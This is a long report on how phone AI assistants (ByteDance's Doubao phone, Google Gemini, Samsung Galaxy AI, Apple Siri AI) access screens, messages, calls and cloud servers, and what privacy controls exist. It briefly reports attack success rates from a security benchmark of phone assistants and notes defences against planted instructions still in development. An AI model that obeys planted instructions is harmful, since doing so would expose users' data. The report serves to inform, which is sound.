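Later security research doesn't settle why the companies blocked the phone either. Zou and colleagues published their tests in February 2026, so the companies can't have relied on them in December. The results do suggest that the security worry was reasonable. But a block can protect both users and a company's revenue, and outsiders can judge its effects more easily than the company's motives.

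An app that objects only to screen reading and imitated taps should be willing to give an assistant safer access through a few narrow functions. If it refuses that too, or charges a high price for it, security probably isn't its only reason. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist, told Singapore Management University in an interview that he expects apps and assistants will have to compromise through paid interfaces and shared revenue. He was surprised that ZTE had granted such deep access without the app developers' consent.

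### Functions in place of the screen

WeChat could instead offer functions for assistants to call, as Android apps can through AppFunctions. A function for sending a message would need only the contact and the text, so the assistant wouldn't capture the chat list, which shows other people's latest messages.

Zou and colleagues designed a system called Aura on this principle. The phone's main assistant interprets the request and divides it into tasks, but it can't operate other companies' apps. It passes each task to a small agent belonging to the relevant app, with only the details needed for that task. A protected part of the operating system checks the identity of both sides, removes sensitive data where it can, and records what they do.

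The team compared Aura with the Doubao assistant on MobileSafetyBench, a set of test tasks for phone assistants. Aura completed 94.3 percent of the low-risk tasks, against roughly 75 percent for Doubao. In the high-risk tasks, attacks on Aura succeeded 4.4 percent of the time. The paper gives Doubao's rate as about 40 percent in one place and over 50 percent in another. These results come from Aura's own designers, and no phone maker sells the system. Aura also needs app developers to build the agents, and ByteDance turned to using the screen because developers were unwilling to cooperate.

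Some Chinese companies have begun to cooperate. According to Sacks, Alipay has opened a portal called Zhixiabao that gives AI agents access to services such as food delivery and finance. This suggests that Alipay objected at least partly to ByteDance's method rather than to assistants in general, although the portal also keeps the customer inside Alipay. The map service Gaode and the office app Feishu support the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI systems to other software. Meituan, which sells tickets and restaurant meals, does not support it.

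Agreed functions have a drawback for users. If WeChat decides which functions exist, it also decides what people can do with their own messages. It might offer a function for ordering from its own shops but none for comparing prices elsewhere. Ma imagines Tencent building an assistant that sends requests to the small apps inside WeChat, and expects other companies would feel they had to join. Such an assistant might capture fewer screens than ByteDance's, but it would give Tencent a fuller record of what people ask for.

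Other phone makers have continued with screen reading. Zou and colleagues class Honor's assistant, YOYO, with Doubao as working through privileged system access. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI assistants and found that they turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users. Some turned the permissions off after the task, but others left them on after being asked to hail a ride with the app Didi. Turning on these permissions without notice is arguably worse for consent than the Doubao phone's arrangement, because people who check the accessibility settings expect to find only what they have switched on themselves.

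ByteDance was still pursuing the idea in March 2026, exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and other device makers. Sacks found no rule preventing these companies from granting an assistant the same permissions. A second Doubao phone will do more of its AI processing on the device in response to privacy concerns, according to PulseAugur's *Doubao AI Phone Gen 2 Launches with Enhanced Privacy and App Collaboration*, an automated summary of a report by the technology site Pandaily. The phone will also support agent-to-agent protocols, which let an assistant send requests to an app's own agent instead of using the app's screen. These protocols will work with WeChat only if Tencent provides an agent that accepts such requests.

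## Gemini reading screens and operating apps on Android

Google makes both Android and Gemini, so unlike ByteDance, it did not need a phone maker's help to get its assistant into the operating system. It has expanded Gemini's access to the phone in stages. In August 2024, Google let people open Gemini on top of the app they were using and ask about what was on their screen. *Android is reimagining your phone with Gemini* (Samat, 2024) gives the example of asking about a YouTube video while watching it.

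In May 2026, Google announced Gemini Intelligence, a larger set of functions. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes app automation, a way to fill in forms using the owner's data, and Magic Cue, which works in the background. App automation had probably reached users by July, because Google's privacy pages had rules for it by then. Android Authority's *Why I’m excited (and a little uneasy) about Android Halo’s always-on AI* (2026), published at the end of July, describes Android Halo, a strip at the top of the screen that shows an assistant's progress, as due later that year.

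An owner who asks Gemini for help on the phone may be using any of four functions, and the privacy settings differ for each.

| Function | What Gemini receives | Where the data goes | Default | How finely users can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen context | A screenshot, and sometimes the web address and other page details | Google's servers | Active until the user turns it off | All apps or none |
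| Connected apps | Emails, files, events and photos; for messages and calls, also contacts and logs | Google's servers | Off until the user connects an app | App by app |
| Notifications | The text of notifications, including those from messaging apps | Not documented | Off, but the same switch controls timers | All apps or none |
| App automation | Screenshots of the app while Gemini works in it | Google's servers | Runs only when the user asks | Off entirely; Google has promised a switch for each app |

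In its May announcement, Google said it protects background features such as Magic Cue with Private Compute Core, a walled-off part of the phone, and Private AI Compute, a confidential cloud. It did not promise the same protection there for the four functions in the table. Many Gemini Intelligence features run on the same infrastructure as Google's other products, so users of those features depend mainly on Google's policy to protect their data.

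### Asking about the screen

When someone taps "Ask about this screen", Gemini receives a screenshot. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying FAQ, Google's image-recognition technology, Lens, then identifies what the screenshot shows and reads the text. Google treats the result like any other prompt, so it can save the screenshot in the user's history.

The user starts each request, unlike with Recall, which takes snapshots automatically. But as in the restaurant booking, asking about one message also sends Google anything else Ana wrote that is on the screen.

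The anoni.net community's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) summarises an October 2026 check of the Android settings by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Screen context stays active until the user turns off an option called "Use screen and app data", which users can't set for individual apps. Someone who wants Gemini's help with recipes but never with private chats must either remember not to call it up in a chat or turn off screen context everywhere.

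That same month, Apple let users exclude individual apps from Siri AI, a change Klosowski (2026) welcomed on EFF's behalf in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. EFF wants Google to offer the same choice for screen context and notifications. Until it does, only an app's developer can protect that app individually. *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Signal added such protection in November.

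### Connected apps

Connected apps give Gemini content directly, without a screenshot. If a user connects Gmail, for example, Gemini can search the inbox for a flight confirmation. EFF found in October that the list of connected apps is opt-in and that users can remove apps one at a time, though it thought the process was not very intuitive. Signal isn't on the list because it doesn't support the function.

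EFF's description matches Google's current settings, but Google has been less clear about consent in the past. On 7 July 2025, it changed Gemini so that people could use it with Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities even if they had turned off their Gemini history. Kaspersky complained in *Is a Gemini AI update about to kill privacy* that this gave Gemini access without explicit consent. Google told users by email that Gemini "will soon be able to help you use" those apps, which sounds more like an announcement than a request for consent.

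HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* was more favorable to the change. Turning off the history had previously disabled these functions, so people who wanted them had to let Google keep more data. After the change, users could choose the apps individually while letting Google keep less. HotHardware seems right about the effect of the change, and Kaspersky's complaint is mostly about how Google introduced it.

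Some details of the current settings could still surprise users. Gmail and Google's other Workspace apps stop working with Gemini when the user turns off the history, but turning it on again restores access to every app that was connected before. Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what Gemini has already saved from it. Gemini may also keep using an email for days after the user deletes it in Gmail.

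### Notifications

Gemini can read, summarise and answer notifications through a connected app that Google's privacy page called "Utilities" in July 2026 and "device assistance" in October. Before the name changed, EFF found that this includes notifications from WhatsApp and Signal. Gemini can therefore read messages shown in an app's notifications even if the developer has chosen not to connect the app to Gemini.

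Gemini can't read notifications by default; the user has to turn on Device Assistance. But EFF noted in October that basic functions such as setting a timer also need Device Assistance, and it believes most people already have it on. If so, the opt-in doesn't mean much, because many people will have agreed to notification access just to use those basic functions.

Two other settings can help. The owner can revoke the Google app's access to notifications in Android's settings, which stops it from reading notifications from any app. The owner can also set a messaging app to leave the text out of its notifications, but this protects only that app's messages, and the owner loses the previews too.

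EFF could find nothing in Google's documentation about what the company collects, stores or receives when Gemini reads notifications. When EFF asked, Google replied that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data". EFF concluded that no technical limit stops Google from getting the notification text. Google's vague reply doesn't prove that, but users can't rely on a limit that Google hasn't described.

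### Letting Gemini work in an app

During app automation, Gemini takes screenshots that, in Google's words, "can include any info visible in the app". If the user's Gemini history is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. That history is on by default for users aged 18 or over.

Under the default settings, a person who asks Gemini to order dinner may be sending Google's reviewers screenshots that show their home address and past orders. ByteDance promised not to keep the Doubao phone's screenshots on its servers or train on them. Google's default is less protective, although Google at least publishes what it does, while outsiders couldn't fully check ByteDance's promise.

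Google advises against using automation for "tasks involving sensitive information" and tells users not to type login or payment details into Gemini chats. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because users don't know beforehand which pages Gemini will open, and the tasks Google suggests, ordering food and booking taxis, usually need an address.

Gemini Live, Google's spoken conversation mode, lets users share their screen while they talk. By default, Google doesn't use these screenshares to improve its services. This exemption doesn't cover single screenshots sent through "Ask about this screen" or the screenshots from automation, and few users would guess the difference.

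People can turn automation off and still use connected apps. In October 2026, Google's privacy page listed four choices for how often Gemini asks before acting: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". These resemble Android's prompts for the camera or location. They apply to actions, though, so an assistant may already have captured a page before it asks permission to press a button on it.

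Tasks in Gemini, a related function called Gemini Spark until this autumn, can use a web browser on Google's servers, so it doesn't need the phone's screen. Gemini processes the pages it opens there and the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites. The remote browser works only when Gemini history is on.

### Sending a WhatsApp message through Gemini

If a user sends Jason a WhatsApp message calling off a secret meeting, end-to-end encryption stops both Google and WhatsApp from reading it on the way.

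In EFF's example, if the user instead asks Gemini to send the message and "make it a haiku", the request goes to Google, whose model writes the poem. Gemini passes the text to WhatsApp, which encrypts it and sends it to Jason. WhatsApp's encryption works as designed, but Google has a readable copy because the message existed as ordinary text on its servers before WhatsApp received it. Google acknowledges on its privacy page that messages people create and send with Gemini "are not end-to-end-encrypted by Google".

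Google also learns more than the text of a message, because Gemini uses the phone's contacts and its call and message logs to pick the right app and recipient. Encryption wouldn't hide all of this from WhatsApp, which has to know where to deliver a message, but Google normally wouldn't see it.

The user chose to dictate the message to Gemini, even if they haven't thought about where it goes, but Jason, the recipient, made no such choice. If he replies and the user asks Gemini to read out the notification, his words pass through Device Assistance, and Google hasn't documented how it handles them there. WhatsApp doesn't notify him that this has happened.

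Google mentions people in Jason's position on its privacy page. Where it explains European and British data protection law, Google says it processes other people's personal data when, for example, a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact. It bases this on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require the contact's consent.

### How long Google keeps it

Until November 2026, a single setting, Keep Activity, controlled whether Google saved a user's Gemini history and whether it used that history to train AI models. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reports no difference between paid and free accounts, based on a check of Google's help pages on 8 November.

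With the setting on, Google keeps chats, uploads and shared screens for 18 months. Users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit, and delete items themselves. EFF's earlier article said Google stored this history forever by default, which doesn't match the 18-month default in Google's 2026 notices.

Human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years. They are separated from the user's account, so deleting the history doesn't remove them. They can still identify people, for example when a screenshot of a conversation includes names.

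Sources disagree about how long Google keeps chats when the history is off, because Google changed the limit. Its privacy page gave a limit of 72 hours on 24 March 2025 (Google, 2025), and still did in the versions of July and 26 October 2026. On 16 November, Google changed the page to say that it would save future chats for "around 2 months". *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* reported the change the next day (Dellinger, 2026). EFF's figure of 72 hours was correct when EFF published it.

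| | Google's rule on 26 October 2026 | Google's rule from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| History on | 18 months unless the user changes it | 18 months unless the user changes it |
| History off, or a temporary chat | 72 hours | About two months |
| Training AI models | Follows the history setting | Has its own setting |

On 17 November, the Gemini app's settings still showed a 72-hour retention period, and McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that the new rule would reach users worldwide in the coming weeks. For anyone turning the history off in December, it is safer to assume that Google will keep new chats for two months, whatever the app displays.

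The change lets people keep a history without letting Google train on it. But Google will keep chats about 20 times as long as before for those who refuse the history altogether, presumably the users who care most about privacy. OpenAI keeps temporary ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days and Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default, though both may hold some for longer. Google declined to tell Dellinger why it needs two months. In its blog post, Google says only that the change will help make Gemini safer as AI systems get smarter.

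Reports also differ on the new defaults. McNeal writes that both history and training are off by default. Сизов (2026) reports in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* that both are initially off only for people who had already turned Keep Activity off. For everyone else, history stays on and training is a separate choice. Сизов's account is more detailed and fits better with Google's earlier default, so most existing users probably still have a saved history.

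Turning the history off doesn't rule out human review. In 2025, Google told the news site Engadget that with the history off, chats "are not being reviewed or used to improve AI models", according to HotHardware. Under its narrower 2026 notices, Google doesn't train on those chats but still uses them to protect "Google, our users and the public", including with help from human reviewers.

Sending feedback is another exception. If a user with the history off reports a bad answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. A user who reports that Gemini misread Ana's message may therefore cause Google to keep that message far longer than it otherwise would.

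### Which safeguards exist

Google's May announcement mixed safeguards that already worked with others that it planned to add.

Gemini starts to automate a task only when the user tells it to. While it works, the user can select "View progress" to watch, and can stop it or take over, as Google's October privacy page confirms. If the user switches to something else, a small marker that they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. These controls help an attentive user stop Gemini's mistakes, but they do less to protect privacy, because Gemini may already have taken a screenshot by the time the user sees it open the wrong page.

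Google also says that Gemini can enter only the apps the user allows, "and not the rest of your device". This should keep Gemini from opening the photo gallery while it orders food. In May, however, Google said the setting to turn on automation for specific apps would come "later this year". The limit applies to whole apps, so Gemini may still capture anything displayed in an app it is allowed to use.

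Google says it designed Gemini to ask before making a purchase, but its privacy notice warns that Gemini may buy something or share the user's data by mistake. Google doesn't describe an equivalent check before Gemini captures a page that shows someone else's details. In May, Google was also still building defences against planted instructions.

As of May, Google had promised the activity log but not released it. The company said it would "soon" add AI assistants to Android's Privacy Dashboard, which already lists the apps that have used the camera, microphone or location. The new log would show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* (2026) noted that Google gave no release date and suggested that the log might cover other companies' assistants as well as Gemini.

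Such a log would help an owner notice that an assistant had opened a banking app without being asked. Based on Google's description, it would list the apps but not the screens or messages the assistant captured in them. It would also cover only one day, while Google may keep the chat that led to an entry for two months, or for 18 months if the history is on.

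## Phone features that listen and read in the background

Gemini's screen context and app automation start when the owner asks for something. Google and Samsung phones also have features that work by themselves once the owner has turned them on, such as analysing phone calls as they happen. These features do more of their processing on the phone than Gemini does, which is better for privacy. But consent is harder, because nobody makes a decision at the moment the phone reads or hears something.

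The table also includes call recording and dictation, which the owner starts each time.

| Feature | What it senses | What triggers it | Does it keep raw data? | Does data leave the phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Cue (Google) | Messages, email, calendar, contacts, notes and recent screen activity | Runs by itself after setup | Not stated | Sometimes, to Google's confidential cloud |
| Scam Detection for calls (Google) | Call audio | A possible scam call from someone not in the owner's contacts | No | No |
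| Scam Detection for messages (Google) | Texts from people not in the owner's contacts | A suspicious pattern in the conversation | Messages stay in the app as usual | Only if the owner reports the conversation |
| Call Notes (Google) | Call audio | The owner starts it during a call | Yes, the recording and transcript | No |
| Rambler dictation (Google) | The owner's speech | A tap on the keyboard | Not the audio | Yes, except in offline mode |
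| Now Nudge (Samsung) | What is on the screen | Something it can act on, such as a date in a chat | Not stated | Only if the owner agrees to share it |
| Call recording (Samsung) | Call audio | The owner starts it during a call | Yes, the recording and any transcript | Possibly, for summaries |

### Suggestions from messages and screens

If a friend texts to ask when a flight lands, Magic Cue can find the time in the phone owner's email and suggest it as a reply. To do this, it must have processed the email before the friend asked. According to Google's *Get personal suggestions on your Pixel with Magic Cue*, it processes new data while the phone charges, and suggestions can start 24 hours after setup. Much of the data it processes probably never leads to a suggestion.

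Owners can choose which apps Magic Cue draws on, and can hold down a suggestion to see its source. This is finer control than Gemini's screen context offers. But a single switch covers "recent screen activity", so removing a chat app from the list may not stop Magic Cue from using its messages while they are on screen.

Samsung's nearest equivalent is Now Nudge, on the Galaxy S26. It reads the screen and suggests actions such as adding an event to the calendar or sending money. It can also fill in forms from a data store called Personal Data Intelligence, which Samsung (2026) says it processes on the phone unless the owner agrees to share the data. SlashGear's *Samsung Users* found that this store draws on sources including text message history, call logs, location and sleep data. SlashGear thought Samsung's claim about local processing was probably true, because the phone was under such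 heavy load after the feature was turned on. That is weak evidence, since a phone can process data locally and still send some of it elsewhere.

### Calls and dictation

Scam Detection warns the phone's owner during a call if, for example, the caller asks for payment in gift cards. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the phone does all the processing and stores no audio or transcript. The feature beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes so the other person knows it is on.

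On Google's Pixel phones, Scam Detection is off by default for calls but on for text messages. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which phones already store. The distinction is sensible because people don't expect a phone to keep what they say on a call.

Google has since brought the call feature to the Galaxy S26 in the United States. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says that Scam Detection is off until the owner turns it on, but Samsung's *How to use AI Scam detection on your Galaxy phone* says "The feature is on by default." Galaxy owners have reason to check the setting, because if Samsung's page is right, some of them have a feature analysing their calls that they never turned on.

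Call Notes on Pixel phones records, transcribes and summarizes a call without sending it to Google, according to Android Central's *How to use Call Notes on the Pixel 9*. The phone keeps the results, but owners can have them deleted automatically after a set time, according to Android Authority's *Google just released a convenient way to clean up Call Notes* (2025).

Samsung's phones can also answer a call for the owner. The assistant asks who is calling and why, and records the reply, according to Samsung's *How to use the Call screening feature with AI assistant* (2026). Samsung warns that the conversation appears on the screen even when the phone is locked, so anyone nearby may be able to read what the caller said.

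Rambler, Google's AI dictation, listens only from when the owner taps to start a session until they tap to end it. 9to5Google's *Pixel 11’s Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time* (2026) found that the text appears only after the session ends. Rambler relies on the cloud to produce polished text. Android Authority's *Gboard Rambler has a usage limit* (2026) reports that it switches to simpler offline dictation when there is no connection or the owner reaches a usage limit. Android Authority says the audio isn't stored. However, Rambler has a dictionary that saves words the owner has spoken.

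### How Google protects ambient data

Ambient data is what a phone picks up from its sensors or normal operation, such as background sound, notifications and screen content. Google names Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute and protected KVM as technologies that protect it.

Private Compute Core is a sandbox within Android for features that need a lot of this data. One of the first was Now Playing, which identifies music playing nearby. Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues (2022), in *Private Compute Core Architecture*, explain that features in the sandbox have no permission to use the internet. They reach servers through a separate program, whose core code Google publishes. In the 2022 design, this program could do three things:

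- download AI models
- look up information without the server learning which item the phone retrieved
- contribute to model training or statistics in which the server sees only combined results from many phones

The features can be closed source, so outsiders can inspect how data leaves the sandbox more easily than what happens inside it. Apps can refuse to pass their screen content to the sandbox, and a secure window also keeps its content out.

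Protected KVM is a hypervisor, software that runs separate simulated computers (virtual machines) on the phone. It can isolate an AI model and the data it uses from the rest of Android. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* reports that the testing laboratory Dekra evaluated it for the SESIP Level 5 certificate, which requires resistance to skilled and well-funded attackers. The certificate covers the hypervisor, but not the AI features that run on it or what they do with the data.

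Private AI Compute is Google's confidential cloud for work too demanding for the phone. It is built to receive private content such as a person's email, which none of the three functions in the 2022 design would have sent to a server for processing. The phone encrypts the request, and servers decrypt it inside hardware enclaves before Google's own AI chips process it. The servers are designed never to save user data to disk.

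Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that the work took 100 person-days, including 15 on the public report. They found several weaknesses, including one that might let an attacker use timing to work out who had sent a request, though they rated it hard to exploit. The review didn't cover the AMD-based platform that provides the enclaves. It also didn't cover the phone apps that use the service, so it doesn't show whether Magic Cue sends more data than it needs.

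The reviewers concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data, for example by authorising a modified server that copies everything it receives. They thought this risk was unavoidable, because AI chips have to work on unencrypted data and Google makes the chips. In 2024, Google said that sealed computing, a similar kind of technology, "ensures no one, including Google, can access the data". The audit doesn't support that claim for Private AI Compute.

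Pixel owners can check a network log to see when their phone has used Private AI Compute. At the time of the review, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the evidence showing which software the servers run.

### One choice for many situations

These protections limit who can see the data. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, point out that local processing "answers only where computation occurs". In their example, permission to read the calendar doesn't determine whether an assistant may combine an event with an email, store what it infers, or later include that inference in a message. Both work for Google, though the paper isn't an official company assessment.

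The problem gets worse over time. Suppose Ana's friend turns on Magic Cue in September because it is handy for flight times. In February, Ana writes to her friend that her father is back in hospital. The September decision covers this message too, although neither of them had anything like it in mind at the time.

Owners may also have turned these features on hastily. According to Tom's Guide's *How to turn on Galaxy S26's Now Nudge, and how it works*, the phone's setup process shows a screen listing its main AI features, and owners who continue and accept the terms turn on Now Nudge. Magic Cue has its own settings page, but Android Authority's reviewer gave it all the access it requested, including messages, email and screen activity, to see it at its best. Ordinary owners have the same reason to grant this access, because the suggestions depend on what Magic Cue can read.

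It might be more practical to ask the owner for permission again after a few months, and to show examples of what the feature has read in the meantime, than to ask for every message. Asking that often would defeat the purpose of a background feature.

An on-screen indicator doesn't solve this either. A phone's microphone symbol is useful because it is usually absent, so people notice when it appears. A symbol for Magic Cue would have to be there all day, and the owner would soon learn nothing from it about which message the phone was reading. Google's indicator for Rambler avoids this problem because each dictation is short.

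### When one phone analyses both voices

Suppose a nurse calls a patient, Tom, from a hospital number that isn't in his contacts. Tom has turned on Scam Detection, and his Pixel treats the call as a possible scam. The phone beeps and starts to analyse the conversation, including what the nurse says about his test results. If Google's description is accurate, no audio or transcript remains after the call.

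The nurse hears the beep but can't tell from it what is happening, and she might take it for a fault on the line. She can't turn the analysis off, and she could ask Tom to do so only if she knew about it. Tom has good reason to want the protection, and the analysis exposes her very little, but he made the choice for both of them.

If Tom starts Call Notes, the phone plays a spoken notice to the nurse by default, according to Google's *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls*. She learns more from this notice than she did from the beep, but the phone also saves what she says. In June 2025, Android Authority's *Pixel 9's Call Notes feature could soon get sneakier (APK teardown)* found signs in the app's code that Google might let owners replace the spoken notice with a chime, which would be easier to miss.

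Samsung's phones also announce a recording, but only to people already on the call. If Tom adds a doctor after the recording has started, the doctor hears no notice. Samsung's *How to record phone calls on Galaxy phones* tells the owner to inform people who join later.

If Tom misses the call, a Pixel feature called Take a Message can record and transcribe what the nurse says. Tom may then choose to donate the recording and transcript to Google, which stores them for up to two years without identifiers, according to Google's *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private*. They may still contain Tom's name if the nurse said it.

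### US recording laws

US federal law generally lets a person record a call they are taking part in, a rule known as one-party consent. California and several other states require everyone on the call to consent. PhoneArena's *Google makes it possible to record phone calls on the Pixel 9* says that announcing the recording satisfies this requirement in many states, since people who object can hang up.

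These laws may apply to Scam Detection even though it makes no recording. California's wiretapping law also covers attempts to learn the contents of a call in transit, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in its account of *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had called companies that used Google's customer service software, which transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the staff. The plaintiffs said they had never agreed to this.

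In February 2025, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether Google had broken the law. The court treated Google as an outsider listening in, rather than as a tool of the companies, like a tape recorder. Its reason was that Google had the technical capability to use the calls for its own purposes, "regardless of whether it actually makes use of that data", as quoted by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

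The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar result in a case against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes phone orders for restaurants. A Domino's customer said the company had recorded her details without her knowledge. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge relied on the allegation that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own product.

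A federal court in Illinois took a different view in January 2026, considering only federal law. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), callers to dental clinics complained about a phone service that transcribed calls and analysed their mood. The court dismissed the claim because it considered the transcription and analysis part of the provider's ordinary business. Using call data to improve the AI was "at minimum incidental" to the service, according to the legal blog Inside Class Actions.

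The capability argument may also be weakening in California. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts *Ambriz* with a later appeals court ruling that routine website tracking had caused no actual harm. The law firm Fisher Phillips interprets another ruling by the same appeals court, about website chats, as requiring proof that an interception actually occurred. Neither ruling was about phone calls.

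All the call cases involve services that businesses had chosen for their own lines, so how the cases apply to a customer's phone is partly a guess. The capability test seems to favour Scam Detection, because Google can't use audio that never leaves the phone. A Samsung call summary made in the cloud looks closer to *Ambriz*, especially since Samsung's *Data processing for Galaxy AI* (2025) says that data from cloud features may be used to train models. A notice would help either company argue that the other caller had consented, but a beep with no explanation would help much less.

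### Samsung's on-device-only setting

Owners of Samsung phones can keep call summaries out of the cloud by turning on "Process data only on device". The setting applies to all of Samsung's own AI features, known as Galaxy AI, so owners don't have to check where each one runs. EFF has asked Google and Apple to offer a similar setting.

Matei (2025), in *Use Galaxy AI without sending data to Samsung*, listed what the switch costs on a Galaxy S24+.

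| Area | Still works | Stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and recordings | Live translation, transcripts and summaries | Nothing |
| Writing | Chat translation, grammar, suggested replies | Composing, summarising and organising text |
| Notes | Translation and transcription | Summaries, formatting, spelling correction, cover images |
| Web pages | Translation | Summaries and reading highlights aloud |
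| Pictures | AI-generated wallpaper | Generative photo editing and all drawing tools |

Someone worried about calls loses little, because every call feature on the list still works. People who mainly use Galaxy AI to edit photos lose almost everything they turned it on for. The losses also depend on the phone. SlashGear found that the two-year-old Galaxy S23 Ultra lost many more features than an S25 Ultra, which kept most of them.

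The switch also keeps the owner's data out of Samsung's model training, since Samsung says it doesn't train on data from features that run on the phone. But the switch doesn't reduce what the phone reads or records. Now Nudge can still read Ana's messages on the screen, and anyone who can unlock the phone can still play a recorded call.

Samsung's "Process data only on device" switch also doesn't affect other companies' assistants, including Gemini, even though Gemini is a prominent part of Samsung's phones. An owner who turns on the switch and then asks Gemini about a chat still sends Google a screenshot of the chat.

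## Siri AI and Apple's private cloud

Apple has no on-device-only switch like Samsung's. When a request is too demanding for the iPhone, Siri AI can send it to Private Cloud Compute, a cloud system that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't read the data. This is a stronger promise about the servers than Google makes for most Gemini requests. But for the first six weeks, iPhone owners had little control over what Siri AI could see on the screen.

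### What Siri AI can reach

Apple first previewed these abilities in June 2024. In its demonstration, a user asked Siri about their mother's flight and lunch plans, and Siri found the details in Mail and Messages. Apple then delayed the launch and agreed to pay $250 million to settle a false advertising lawsuit, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026). It released Siri AI with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, for the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max and all iPhone 16 and later models. The feature is optional, and Apple doesn't offer it on iPhones in the EU or mainland China.

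Siri AI's "personal context" lets it use the owner's messages, emails, photos and other data to answer questions. Apple (2026) gives the example of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. To do this, Siri AI searches the Spotlight index, which the iPhone's ordinary search also uses. The index can include content from other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight.

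Onscreen awareness lets the owner ask about whatever the phone is displaying. Someone who gets a text about a potluck dinner can ask Siri what to bring without copying the message. Siri AI can also act in apps, for example by drafting an email or editing and sharing photos. Apple says the index and the App Toolbox, which Siri AI uses for these actions, work entirely on the device.

Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, says the new Siri is far more powerful, but "at the cost of deeper access". He also points out that enabling Siri AI merges it with Spotlight, so people who pull down on the screen to find an app or a phone number, as they have for years, now invoke the assistant too.

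### One request, from the phone and back

Suppose the user asks, "Which restaurant did Ana suggest, and is it open on Friday?" Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, its privacy page of October 2026, describes the path such a request can take:

1. The phone either processes the request itself or sends it to Private Cloud Compute.
2. If the request goes to the cloud, a server works out what the answer needs. It may need processing on the phone, current information from the web, or data from the phone's apps.
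3. The phone supplies what Siri needs from its apps. Here, that means finding Ana's message in the Spotlight index.
4. Siri looks up the opening hours on the web.
5. Private Cloud Compute sends its result to the phone and doesn't retain the user's data.

The phone doesn't show on screen whether it has used the cloud. Apple's privacy page doesn't specify how much of Ana's message the phone sends to the server for the model to interpret. The index stays on the phone, but a passage found in a search could still leave the phone. Klosowski warns that content from secure messaging apps could be sent this way without the user's knowledge.

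Apple's promise to keep nothing applies to Private Cloud Compute. Other parts of Siri do leave records with Apple.

| Data | What Apple keeps |
|---|---|
| Content processed in Private Cloud Compute | Nothing |
| Search requests, including web questions asked through Siri | The query, unless the owner turns off "Help Apple Improve Search" |
| The type of request, whether it succeeded, device details and sometimes approximate location | Kept for up to two years |
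| Audio of the owner's voice | Nothing, unless the owner opts in to help improve Siri |
| Conversations in the Siri app | An end-to-end encrypted copy in iCloud, which Apple can't read |

Opting in to help improve Siri also overrides the setting in the second row, so Apple then stores searches made through Siri either way.

Apple keeps the request details in the third row under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the owner's account. This makes it hard to build a profile of one person, but it doesn't remove what the person said. If Ana's friend asks Siri about the side effects of a medicine that Ana's father takes, Apple may store the question as a search, along with any name in it.

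### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system, which it introduced in 2024.

"Stateless computation" means a server uses the data only to answer the request and doesn't keep it afterwards. "No privileged runtime access" means nobody, including an Apple engineer repairing a fault, can look inside the server while it is working. Apple also requires "enforceable guarantees", so the technology itself has to impose these limits.

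"Non-targetability" means that an attacker who has taken over one server and wants a particular person's data shouldn't be able to steer that person's requests to that server.

The last requirement, "verifiable transparency", lets outsiders check the other four. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers, and the phone uses remote attestation to check that a server is running it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the server's hardware signs a certificate with a fingerprint of the code, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. If the fingerprint matches one on the public list, the phone encrypts the request so that only the checked software can read it. Otherwise, it does not send the request.

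If Apple wanted to save everyone's requests secretly, it would have to change the server software, which would change the fingerprint, and iPhones would reject the server. Apple could approve the new version and add it to the list, but researchers could then examine the software and find the change. This is a real improvement on a written privacy policy, because a company running ordinary servers can start saving data at any time without outsiders being able to tell.

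### The extension to Google Cloud

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud. Apple wanted more powerful servers for its most demanding tasks, and it had worked with Google on its new AI models, which use technology from Gemini.

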